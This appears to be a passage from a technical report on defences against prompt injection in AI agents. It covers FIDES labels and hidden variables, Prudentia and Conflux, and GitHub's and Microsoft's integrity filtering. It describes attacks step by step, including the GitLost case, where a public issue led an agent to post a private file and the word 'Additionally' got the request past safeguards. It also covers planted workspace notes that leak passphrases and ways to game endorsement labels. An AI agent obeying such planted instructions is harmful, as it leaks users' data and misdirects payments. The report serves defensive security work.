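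The policies in the experiments were looser than the formula. For payments, password changes and most other consequential tools, Costa and colleagues checked only the decision to call the tool and ignored the labels of its arguments. An attacker's text therefore couldn't start a payment, but it could supply the account number for a payment the user had requested.

### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

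With the labelled loop alone, the agent could no longer act after reading its first untrusted document. To prevent this, when a tool returns a field that would worsen the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a *hidden variable* and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and FIDES substitutes the content just before the call runs.

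For example, a user might ask the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planning model requests the emails, receives a name such as "read_emails_0", and puts that name in the message field of its next call. Because the model never sees the emails, nothing in them can affect its choice of tool or recipient. The message is still untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted messages while requiring a trusted recipient.

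If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to a *quarantined model*, a separate model call without tools, and stores the answer in another hidden variable with an untrusted label. An email could still trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary, but not into sending anything. Zhou and colleagues explain that in ELBA, by contrast, a sub-agent can keep its tools after reading untrusted text because its label limits what it can do with them.

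Neither device is enough when the next step depends on what the text says. If a user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model must determine whether there is one. It can *inspect* the hidden variable, which puts the full text in its context and worsens the context's label for the rest of the task, or it can query the quarantined model with a question that has only a few possible answers.

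### Labels that limit the size of an answer

FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and it records the type of answer in the label. Types have an order too, with a yes-or-no answer (bool) at the bottom and free text (string) at the top:

bool ⊑ list of options ⊑ string

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no as grounds for an action and reject untrusted free text, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. In the calendar task, the only information the planning model receives is that a meeting request exists. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

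Two of these yes-or-no labels combine into another yes-or-no label, so the combined label doesn't add up the bits. An agent that has seen 20 such answers would still have the label for a single answer, although 20 answers have more than a million possible combinations. *Trident* (2026), another system with a separate model for untrusted data, keeps a running budget for the information it discloses to its planning model.

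Payments usually require more information than a yes or no. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a banking agent that takes an account number and an amount from an untrusted file and has to endorse both before it can pay. A ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, which is too little for a paragraph of instructions but enough to send money to the wrong person. A system can count the bits in such values, but whether to trust them depends on what the user chose to delegate.

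### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee covers direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues prove it for confidentiality, under the name *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect on the stored data of the steps that the agent actually took. Take any two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, with the same public part and different secrets. Then the public parts of *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also be the same:

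*d*₁ =ₚ *d*₂ ⟹ *g*(*d*₁) =ₚ *g*(*d*₂)

Here =ₚ means "has the same public part as". So if the steps stay fixed, changing the secrets doesn't change the public part, and no chain of steps can copy a secret into a public file.

But an agent's choice of steps can depend on a secret. If it reads a confidential file and then opens one public page instead of another, someone who can see its tool calls may work out part of the file's contents, even though the agent copied nothing. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

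Untrusted data can also influence which steps the agent chooses, as one of the paper's worked examples happens to show. A user asks an agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The software hides the channel names and message text from the planning model, but not the number of messages in each channel. The model picks an empty channel and adds Alice, and its context stays trusted. Anyone able to post in those channels could have changed which one she joined. That is harmless on Slack, but an agent told to pay whichever supplier has the most open tickets would have the same weakness.

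### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For example, if an attack used the body of an email, they treated every email body as untrusted. The attacker knew which tools the agent had.

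When the agents ran on GPT-4o with the policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the hidden variables are there mainly to help the agent finish its work.

AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few attacks as successful with the checks on, but the researchers discounted these after reading the records. In some, the agent had only attempted an action and the policy had blocked it. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's answer, such as one that made it recommend a particular destination. This exclusion matters inside a company, because Eve's attack on Bob only changed an answer. FIDES would label such an answer untrusted, but Bob would be protected only if the software blocked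 the answer or he noticed the label.

The share of tasks that each agent completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments, was as follows:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, checks off | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
| Basic agent, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 was 6.3 points behind the basic agent, so a capable model can work with hidden variables fairly well. But a company that replaced an unprotected basic agent with FIDES and turned the checks on would lose 23 points, going from 84 to 61 percent of tasks completed.

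On the travel tasks, however, FIDES did worse than the basic agent. With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed 41 percent of them and the basic agent completed 73 percent. Many of those tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, so hiding data made the work harder for no benefit.

The right steps depend on untrusted data in 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks, but only 10 percent of the travel tasks and 5 percent of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES stops these on purpose. Unfortunately, the purchasing agent does much the same thing whenever it opens a ticket.

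### Newer results and the cost of approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Commercial agents often ask the user to approve every consequential action, so a basic agent that completes 84 percent of its tasks may be interrupting someone all day. The researchers, several of whom also worked on FIDES, counted how many tasks each agent could finish without any approval. They also tested Prudentia, an extended version of FIDES. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, they found:

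| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia's planning model has access to the labels and policies, and it must output an explanation of its plan before it opens a hidden variable. It can also prompt the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. Because of the extra planning, Prudentia used about 32,000 input tokens per banking task with the o4-mini model, compared with 5,400 for FIDES.

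The approval counts rest on the assumption that users approve honest requests and stop attacks, which is doubtful when the attacker is a colleague. If Ana in finance endorses a salesperson's whole ticket, everything in it becomes trusted, including any lie, and she gives up the ten later chances to notice something odd. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screens to future work, but suggest that the screens show where the data came from.

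Researchers outside Microsoft tested the FIDES policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). They enforced it on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, apparently without hidden variables, and added a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The agent completed 33.2 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7 percent without the policy. Attacks still had an effect in 0.3 percent of runs, always through the agent's final answer, which the policy didn't check.

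The same agent did better under their own policy, completing 62.5 percent of tasks, and 0.2 percent of attacks had an effect. The policy checks each action separately and can allow one even after the agent has read untrusted text, provided the user asked for that effect and the target has an acceptable origin. This suggests that much of the loss in completed tasks comes from distrusting the whole context. But the policy depends on the user's honesty, so it wouldn't stop a salesperson who directly asks for a false payment.

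These tests used older models than companies can buy now. The gains from GPT-4o to o1 suggest that newer models would handle hidden variables even better. But if a task's next step depends on untrusted text, a newer model would not change the result of the check, which doesn't depend on the model's ability.

### When company files count as trusted

Costa and colleagues assume in their analysis of tasks that only untrusted sources can contain injections. They also treat a corporate database as trusted, so their analysis does not cover a dishonest employee who can write to it. Kolluri and colleagues likewise exclude instructions planted in a trusted source.

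Other researchers draw a similar line between internal and external sources. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, instructs its office assistant to rank company records above outside documents because they are "not subject to outside incentives". But a salesperson whose friend is a supplier has such an incentive. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) includes attacks through trusted sources in its classification, but it also describes a system that trusts all email from internal senders. Microsoft's released tools also label files from private code repositories as trusted.

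In one test from *APEX-Harm* (2026), a note in a shared workspace told the agent to save a project's passphrase to a shared folder before analysing some data. GLM 5.3 Flash did so and then finished the analysis correctly, so the user would have had little reason for suspicion. Fixed attacks of this kind succeeded against that model 67 percent of the time. If FIDES labelled the workspace as trusted, its integrity check would let the agent obey the note, and only a confidentiality label on the passphrase could prevent the leak.

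In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues treated Slack messages as untrusted. With GPT-4o, the basic agent completed 93 percent of the Slack tasks without the checks and 20 percent with them, while FIDES completed 48 percent. A company that instead distrusted everything its staff wrote could expect a similar drop in completed tasks.

### Writer sets for the purchasing agent

Writer sets fall between these extremes. Costa and colleagues define them but don't test them, so the following application to the purchasing agent is this report's own untested analysis.

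Let *F* = {Ana, Ben, Cleo} be the finance staff. The grounds for a payment are the decision to pay and the values in the payment, such as the account number and the amount. The rule is that every possible writer of those grounds must work in finance:

*W*(grounds) ⊆ *F*

The user's request also needs a writer set. FIDES trusts whatever the user types, but under this rule a request from Dan in sales has the label {Dan}, so the agent can't make a payment based on it. Labelling requests this way fixes a weakness in agent defences that omit Biba's invocation rule.

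Now suppose Dan files a ticket and Ana asks the agent to deal with it. Without hidden variables, the context changes as follows:

| What the agent has just read | Writer set of the context | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | {Ana} | Yes |
| Supplier list | {Ana, Ben, Cleo} | Yes |
| Dan's ticket | {Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan} | No |
| Wiki page | All 5,000 employees | No |
| Invoice | All 5,000 employees and the supplier | No |

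Hidden variables keep the ticket, the wiki page and the invoice out of the context, so the context's writer set stays at {Ana, Ben, Cleo}. But the payment still needs a supplier and an amount. The quarantined model can extract the supplier's name from the ticket, and an ordinary tool can look up the account number on the supplier list. FIDES labels the result of a lookup with the writers of both the search term and the list. Dan chose the search term, so the account number's label includes him, and the rule blocks the payment.

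The company could relax the rule for particular values. It could accept any account number on the supplier list, even if an untrusted ticket determined which one. It could also accept the amount from the invoice up to a limit, as *Trident* does in its invoice payment example. Dan could then choose among approved suppliers but couldn't introduce a new account. With 200 suppliers on the list, his choice carries under 8 bits of information. An amount of up to $50,000, specified to the cent, carries about 22 bits.

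Those 30 bits are enough for the fraud in which a salesperson claims $40,000 for a friend who is an approved supplier. Even one bit could be enough. If the agent already has the order and uses the quarantined model only for a yes or no on whether the ticket confirms that the work is finished, Dan can get the money released by falsely writing that it is. The rule therefore has to cover the evidence that the company owes the money, which means that someone other than Dan must confirm the work, as Clark and Wilson require.

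*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a more general rule, under which an action can proceed only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. The system reads these permissions from the company's existing access controls, so nobody has to maintain a separate list of trusted writers for each tool. If only finance staff may pay, the result for the purchasing agent is the same as with *F*. For a laptop repair, the permitted group might be all 5,000 employees, so Dan's ticket would be enough.

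Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no filter can do this from the text alone. Suppose Ana and Dan write the same payment request, but only Ana may make the payment. A filter that checks only the text must treat both requests the same way, so it either blocks Ana's or allows Dan's.

Under their rule, an agent never gains rights by reading more, so the order of its work matters. It can make the payment finance has prepared and then open Dan's ticket, but if it opens the ticket first, it loses the right to pay. If a single payment depends on Dan's text, changing the order doesn't help. The researchers make no claim about how many tasks their system can complete, and in AgentDojo they tested only tasks that read data. Their basic rule also covers the kind of action and not its details, so a separate check is needed to stop a permitted payment from going to the wrong account.

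Writer sets offer no protection if Ana herself is dishonest, because her name alone satisfies the rule. A rule that requires two people needs the joint-approval formulas that followed Clark and Wilson's work.

### Possible writers and actual authors

A company can determine a page's writer set from the page's permissions, which show everyone who could have written it, or from the page's edit history, which shows everyone who did. FIDES defines the first kind of set, while *Conflux* relies on the second.

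Permissions are easy to look up, but they produce very large sets of possible writers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the general problem as label explosion, where every piece of data ends up labeled "everything". One open wiki page is enough to cause it. Today's permissions may also leave out people who could have written the text. If the purchasing page was open to all employees until finance took it over last week, any of them could have written the older parts, so the set has to include everyone who had permission at any time since the text appeared.

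Suppose the history shows that only Ana, Ben and an engineer called Eli have edited the page. If the history is accurate, the company loses no protection by using those three names instead of 5,000. A saboteur who edits the page joins the set, and the rule then blocks any payment based on the page. This change lets the agent use pages written entirely by finance, even if others had permission to change them.

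Eli's name still makes the page unusable for payments, even if Eli only corrected a comma. Any employee could block payments this way, by accident or on purpose. The software could instead give the agent the latest version that only finance staff had edited, though the agent might then miss a genuine correction from someone outside finance.

Using actual authors depends on three things that most companies probably don't have.

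FIDES can label the fields of a record separately, but a wiki page is usually one long field, so an agent that needs only the paragraph on bank details has to count everyone who has edited any part of the page. Software could compare successive versions and credit each sentence to whoever wrote or changed it, but deletions make this harder. If Eli removes the sentence "Confirm new account numbers by phone", the procedure becomes much less safe, even though Eli wrote none of the remaining words. The label on a passage therefore has to include anyone who removed text from it or moved it under a different heading.

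**Trustworthy logs.** Anyone who can alter the edit history can remove their name from it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists an organisation's own users and agents among those who might suppress events or manipulate records. It also warns against relying on an agent's reports of what it did, so the wiki's server should keep the log. Even an accurate log will attribute edits to Ana if a thief makes them with her password. When an agent reads Dan's ticket and then edits a page through Ana's account, the log entry must also include Dan.

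**Survival of copying.** A new document has to keep the authors of everything it draws on. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this the *no-laundering* condition. If *A*(*d*) is the set of recorded authors of document *d*, then for every source *d*′ of that document:

*A*(*d*′) ⊆ *A*(*d*)

Otherwise, Ana could paste Dan's paragraph into a new page, and the agent would see only Ana's name. Their proof assumes that the company's records meet this condition, and several systems try to enforce it for what agents write. When an agent writes somewhere, *Kairos* (2026) gives that place the combined label of everything the agent had already read. *Flowsh* (2026), a command line for agents, stores labels with files so the labels last across sessions. *Trident* is stricter and treats anything written in an earlier agent task as untrusted.

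People also copy text, as Bob might copy Copilot's answer, and then both kinds of writer set can leave out the source. If Ana retypes an amount from Dan's ticket into a finance document, she has in effect endorsed it, perhaps without realising that an agent would treat the figure as hers.

For the purchasing page, a simpler solution than tracking every sentence would be for finance to keep a short version of the payment rules that only Ana, Ben and Cleo have ever been able to edit. The agent could read that instead of the wiki page. The possible writers would then be the same three people who write the supplier list, and the company wouldn't need the edit history to find out whether an engineer had changed the rules.

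## Integrity labels in GitHub's and Microsoft's released tools

GitHub and Microsoft have released tools that label what an agent reads, but none of these tools keeps a full writer set. GitHub's labels depend mostly on the author's relationship to a project, while Microsoft's mark data as trusted or untrusted. By default, both companies trust all code and tickets in private GitHub repositories, so a payment rule that Ana in finance writes there gets the same label as one that Dan in sales writes.

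### GitHub's five levels

GitHub stores the files and history of software projects in *repositories*. People report problems in *issues* and propose changes in *pull requests*, which someone with the right permission can merge into the main version. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an AI agent do routine work on a repository, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. A developer describes the task in plain English, and an event such as a new issue starts the agent. GitHub opened a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to 28 October.

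In its reference documentation, GitHub defines five integrity levels:

| Level | What gets it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and every change in the main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by the repository's owner, members of the organisation that owns it and invited collaborators; text by trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text by outsiders who have contributed before or are making their first contribution |
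| None | Text by newcomers to GitHub and people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by accounts on the workflow's block list |

The developer sets a minimum integrity level for the agent. When the agent requests data from GitHub, a gateway checks each item in the response and removes anything below the minimum before it reaches the model. The gateway logs each removed item's author, the tool call and the reason for removal, but the agent receives only the remaining items.

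This is Biba's strict read rule, with a fixed level for the agent. The agent never loses its rights halfway through a task, as it could under the low-water mark policy, but it can miss important information without knowing it. For example, if a stranger comments that a proposed fix deletes users' files, the gateway may remove the comment, and the agent may then recommend the fix.

The levels are a simple interface to a more general system, which GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. One component contains the GitHub-specific logic and attaches tags such as "approved:myorg/web-app". A small reference monitor then compares sets of tags without interpreting them. A company could in principle tag its wiki pages by department without changing the monitor, but someone would have to write the component that assigns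 the tags.

During preparatory steps that run before the agent starts, the filter applies the minimum level but ignores the block list. If a company blocks a contractor who is still a collaborator on the repository, a preparatory step could download the contractor's comments into a file that the agent could then read.

GitHub also gives each integrity level a separate store for the notes that agents save between runs. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 30 March, this stops an "unapproved" run from reading what a "merged" run wrote. Biba would allow that read. The danger is that a "merged" run could read notes from an "unapproved" one, which separate stores should also prevent.

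### Defaults for public and private repositories

In a public repository, the minimum is "approved" unless the developer chooses another. Private repositories have no minimum, and neither do internal ones, which are open to everyone in a company. GitHub introduced these defaults on 17 March, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March.

Setting a minimum of "approved" on a private repository would change little, because everything in it already has that level. The gateway would remove only items that someone had blocked or marked down. The only minimum that could separate one employee's text from another's is "merged", and it excludes every issue and comment.

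The integrity labels don't distinguish between employees in public repositories either. An engineer who belongs to the organisation but has never worked on the project gets the same level as its lead developer.

Integrity filtering relies on trust in a repository's *maintainers*, the people who look after it, and GitHub Next acknowledges that the filtering "is undermined by betrayals of that trust". In its example, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments throughout the repository, all of which still count as approved. A dishonest maintainer could do the same from their own account.

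Suppose the company with the purchasing agent keeps its tickets as issues in a private repository. Dan's and Ana's tickets would both count as approved. GitHub's list of trusted users can't help, because it only raises integrity levels. To restrict the agent to text from the 3 finance staff, the company would have to block the other 4,997 employees. It would be easier to give finance its own repository, which only those three can open, and limit the agent to it. GitHub has a setting to limit the agent this way, but by default the agent can read every repository its login token can reach.

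### Limits on the agent's actions

GitHub uses other safeguards besides the filter. Its *Under the hood* describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent has read-only access and can only propose changes. The developer lists which kinds of change it may propose and how many of each, such as up to three pull requests. When the agent finishes, other software removes secrets and suspicious links from the proposals, and a separate job carries out whatever is left.

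A second AI check also looks for leaks and malicious code before anything goes through. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this check normally uses the same model as the agent, with different instructions, so text that fools one may well fool the other.

Developers can weaken these protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover custom jobs that a developer adds or agents that have direct permission to write.

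The two kinds of limit work well together. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends a sorting agent with a minimum of "unapproved", which lets it read issues from outside contributors. The agent can only add labels and comments, so a malicious issue can't make it change code. Agents that change code keep the higher minimum.

### Endorsement by label or emoji

Maintainers sometimes want an agent to read a useful report from a stranger. GitHub lets them endorse it by attaching a label such as "human-reviewed". (These are the coloured tags that people use to organise issues.) They can also mark an item down with a refusal label. To work out an item's final level, the gateway takes the first of these rules that applies:

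1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If it has a refusal label, its level is "none".
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, it gets at least "approved".
4. If it has an approval label, it gets at least "approved".
5. Otherwise, it keeps its original level.

If the developer turns on an extra feature, a thumbs-up or heart reaction also raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". By default, only reactions from owners, members and collaborators count. A thumbs-down overrides both a thumbs-up and an approval label.

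An approval label takes effect no matter who attached it, even if it was another agent. GitHub Next gives "triaged" as an example of an approval label, and an agent that sorts issues might add that label. An outsider could write an issue that gets the sorting agent to label it "triaged", and a more powerful agent would then read the issue as approved text. A company should therefore prevent agents from attaching approval labels.

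GitHub's documentation describes no rule against users endorsing their own text. With the default settings this does little harm, because text from anyone whose endorsement counts is already at the "approved" level. But if a developer lets "unapproved" accounts endorse, outside contributors could apparently promote their own comments with a thumbs-up.

A bigger problem is that authors can edit their text after someone endorses it. GitHub's rules check for a label or reaction but don't check which version the maintainer read. An outsider could file a harmless bug report, wait for the "human-reviewed" label and then add instructions for the agent. A safer system would cancel the endorsement after any edit.

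People also use a thumbs-up to mean "thanks" or "I have this problem too", and many of them probably won't remember that it lets an agent act on the text.

These mechanisms don't add a second check on employees. A dishonest employee's comment starts at "approved", so it needs no endorsement. A colleague who noticed it could attach a refusal label, but in a private repository with no minimum integrity level, even an item at level "none" reaches the agent.

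### When "merged" means two people

The "merged" level can come close to the joint-approval label author ∧ reviewer. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if a repository requires an approval before merging, at least two accounts have to take part.

But the level "merged" covers every change in the main version, however it got there. If the repository doesn't require a review, an employee with write permission can merge their own pull request or add a change directly. Even if a review is required, an administrator may be able to skip it.

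A required review also doesn't guarantee that a second person checked the final text. If the author changes the text after the review and the repository keeps the old approval, nobody has checked the final version. An employee might also approve a pull request that they asked an agent to open, in which case the log would show two accounts even though only one person was involved.

Finance could keep its payment rules in a file, require a second member of finance to approve every change, and set the purchasing agent's minimum level to "merged". Dan then couldn't change the rules, even with another salesperson's help. But the agent couldn't read any tickets, because nobody merges tickets. It would have the same problem as a level-2 agent under Biba's strict rules.

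### GitLost and the missing confidentiality check

In 2025, researchers showed how a public issue could make an agent reveal private information. The programmer Simon Willison explained that the issue contained a request to list all the other repositories the targeted user was working on. The user only had to tell the agent to look at the issues, and the agent then opened a public pull request that named private repositories.

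Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated a similar attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. In a post from 6 July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, describes an agent that started work when someone assigned it an issue. It could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and post public comments. The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, disguised as a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting.
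2. Among the questions in the notes was a request for the contents of a file in a private repository.
3. The assignment of the issue started the agent, which read the private file.
4. The agent posted the file's contents in a public comment.

GitHub's safeguards blocked some versions of the request, but adding the word "Additionally" got the request past them. It isn't clear which safeguard failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to the model, while MCP Directory's *GitLost* blames the later scan of the agent's output. Noma used its own repositories, and the private file contained only a title and a short description.

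A stricter integrity filter might not have helped. The gateway filters what the agent fetches from GitHub, but the text of the issue that starts a run can reach the agent by another route. That route removes content such as hidden characters and suspicious links, but it would not change a polite question in plain English.

Only certain people could read the file, but anyone on the internet could read the comment. A check comparing the two groups of readers was clearly missing, and the same check would have stopped the copying between ServiceNow tickets. GitHub Next says its software tracks which text comes from private repositories but doesn't yet block leaks, and that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

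Restricting the agent to one repository would also have prevented the leak. MCP Directory quotes developers who argued that the researchers caused the leak themselves by giving the agent such a powerful token. That's a fair point, and GitHub's documentation advises narrower access, but a company could easily make the same mistake because one token for everything is convenient. Noma suggested adding a warning about shared tokens to the documentation. When The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the attack, GitHub hadn't added the warning or fixed the code.

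InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises Noma's recommendations, which include limiting both the agent's access and what it can publish. These limits would also help against an employee who can't open a restricted repository but could ask the same question in an issue in an ordinary private one, where the issue would count as approved.

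### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft's FIDES needs labels on everything an agent reads, but a company's agent may use tools from many suppliers. Many of these connect through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common format for calling tools and returning results. Microsoft puts the labels in MCP metadata, so software that doesn't support them can still use the tool. A label can cover a whole result or just part of it.

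A tool can publish its policy in the same way. Before a call runs, a policy engine allows it, denies it or asks a person. Microsoft gives an example for sending a message to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program:

| Agent's context | People in the channel | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Anyone | Allow |
| Untrusted | All of them may read the text | Allow |
| Untrusted | Some of them may not read the text | Ask a person |
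| Untrusted | Unknown, because the list didn't load | Deny |

The first row is based on the assumption that if the context is trusted, any decision to share restricted text came from the user. This can be wrong if the context includes text from a dishonest employee. Suppose Dan adds a line to a file in a private repository telling the agent to post a restricted plan in a large channel. If the file is wrongly labeled trusted, the agent's context stays trusted and the policy allows the message without anyone's approval, so the integrity label also disables a confidentiality check.

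GitHub's MCP server, the software that connects agents to GitHub, can now supply integrity labels. It marks everything from public repositories as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. This is cruder than the five levels in Agentic Workflows, because it marks even a maintainer's code as untrusted if the repository is public.

Microsoft describes a rule that would have stopped GitLost by barring an agent from posting publicly once it has read both untrusted and private text. But if an employee plants the request in a private repository, the agent has read only trusted text, and the rule doesn't apply.

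Developers can try the labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, by turning on an experimental setting called FIDES_IFC. The agent then labels its context as FIDES does, but the policies cover only some of GitHub's tools and don't cover any other MCP servers.

Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to tools from other suppliers, but for each tool somebody has to describe its output, write a function that assigns labels and choose or write a policy. A shortcut is to use the descriptions that tools already provide, for example by treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and always requiring a person's approval before a destructive action. This shortcut wouldn't mark a company wiki's pages as untrusted, because the wiki doesn't reach the open internet.

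### Missing labels in Agent Framework

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, where FIDES is an optional module, the developer decides how to label each source and which tools can't run in an untrusted context. Microsoft's documentation gives an internal database as an example of trusted data. But unlike GitHub's MCP server, its sample code marks every issue as untrusted, even those from private repositories, because the developer doesn't control who writes them.

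Developers will forget to label some tools' output, and the module treats unlabeled output as untrusted and public by default. This protects integrity but not confidentiality, although Microsoft calls it secure by default. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the module treats the salaries as public, and a rule against posting private data won't stop the agent from publishing them.

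The documentation is also inconsistent about these cases. One passage describes the untrusted default, but under another, a tool without a label passes on the combined label of its inputs, so a wiki search with a trusted query would return trusted pages. Content that doesn't come from a tool, such as text the developer adds, counts as trusted if it has no label. A cautious developer would label every source explicitly.

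When an action breaks a policy, the module blocks it by default. The developer can have it ask a person instead, or turn enforcement off and only track the labels. Microsoft recommends starting with tracking only, to see how much legitimate work the policy would block.

As of late 2026, few of these features are on unless a developer turns them on:

| Feature | Status | On by default? | Treatment of private repositories |
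|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows | Generally available | Only for public repositories | Approved |
| Endorsement by emoji in the same product | Optional | No | No effect without a minimum level |
| Labels from GitHub's MCP server | Optional | No | Trusted |
| Label checks in Copilot CLI | Experimental | No | Trusted |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Experimental, Python only | No | The developer decides |

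### What a person's approval changes

GitHub's labels and reactions endorse a whole piece of text, similar to how Prudentia's users can endorse a document. In Agent Framework, a person approves a single action. The data behind that action stays untrusted, so the person has to answer more questions.

Microsoft warns that frequent requests for approval erode "vigilance". In a hypothetical case where an employee answers 20 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is malicious, the employee would see a malicious request about once every 50 working days. By then, they would have approved roughly a thousand honest requests and would probably be clicking "approve" out of habit.

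Labels can reduce the number of questions and make each one more informative. Microsoft suggests showing where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to private data. Agent Framework currently shows only the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. That might be enough for an approver to catch a stranger's instruction, but if the request comes from a colleague's ticket, the approver needs to know which colleague wrote it and whether they have authority over the matter.

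### The case for trusting private repositories

Only people the company has let in can access a private repository. GitHub's integrity levels depend on an author's relationship to the project, so most of these people would count as approved anyway. A stricter default would hide ordinary requests from the agent or produce many more questions, and developers might respond by turning the system off.

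Outsiders are also probably the more common threat. Verizon found insiders of any kind in only 12 percent of breaches, and anyone with a GitHub account can try to attack an agent through a public repository. Microsoft (2026) found such attempts against several suppliers' AI agents. One attacker put instructions in an issue, inside an HTML comment that the model could read but a person viewing the issue in a browser couldn't see.

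A private repository often contains text from outsiders. An employee may paste in a customer's email, a program may import support requests, and developers copy code written by strangers. A label based on the repository marks all of this as the company's own writing.

Attackers have also used stolen tokens to extract passwords and other secrets from private repositories, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*. GitHub can hold a malicious workflow until someone approves it, but not in private repositories. An attacker with a token that also had write access could leave instructions for an agent, and the agent's software would treat those instructions as trusted.

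The default seems reasonable for an agent that sorts issues or drafts code for someone to review. It's much harder to defend for an agent that can pay bills or grant access, because any employee who can open an issue could influence decisions about payments or access.

### Verified pages in workplace search

Some workplace products let people mark a page as reliable, which closely resembles endorsement. In Notion, a page's owner can mark it as verified for a set period or indefinitely. Guru prompts a named person to recheck each entry on a schedule. SharePoint Server lets administrators list authoritative pages, and its search engine uses the list when ranking results.

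These marks mainly help people choose between pages or move a page up the search results. They aren't an integrity policy, because an unverified page can still enter the agent's context. If someone had marked Alice's sales report as verified in the Copilot test, Copilot could still have retrieved Eve's report, with its claim to take precedence over all others.

A company could enforce such a mark by having a gateway remove unverified pages before the agent reads them. It would then need to control who can verify pages, cancel the mark whenever a page is edited, and record what each mark is for. An office manager can reasonably verify a page about parking, but that shouldn't let them verify a supplier's new bank account number.

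## CaMeL and Progent: fixing the plan or the permissions before reading

CaMeL and Progent let an agent read almost anything but limit what the text can change, whereas a gateway that removes unverified pages limits what the agent can read. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before it opens any documents. Progent starts with a short list of permitted tool calls and adds to it only with approval. Both stop most planted instructions in tests, but neither checks whether the facts in a document are true. Both also work less well when the document determines what the agent should do, as most tickets do.

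### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but no documents, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the documents but has no tools, like the quarantined model in FIDES. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

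Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the "general" chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. In an example adapted from Nikolaou and colleagues, the planning model writes three lines:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", messages)
send_message(to=address, text="Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter runs them as follows:

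1. It fetches the messages and tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
2. It passes the messages to the reading model, which must return an email address. The address gets the tags of the messages it came from.
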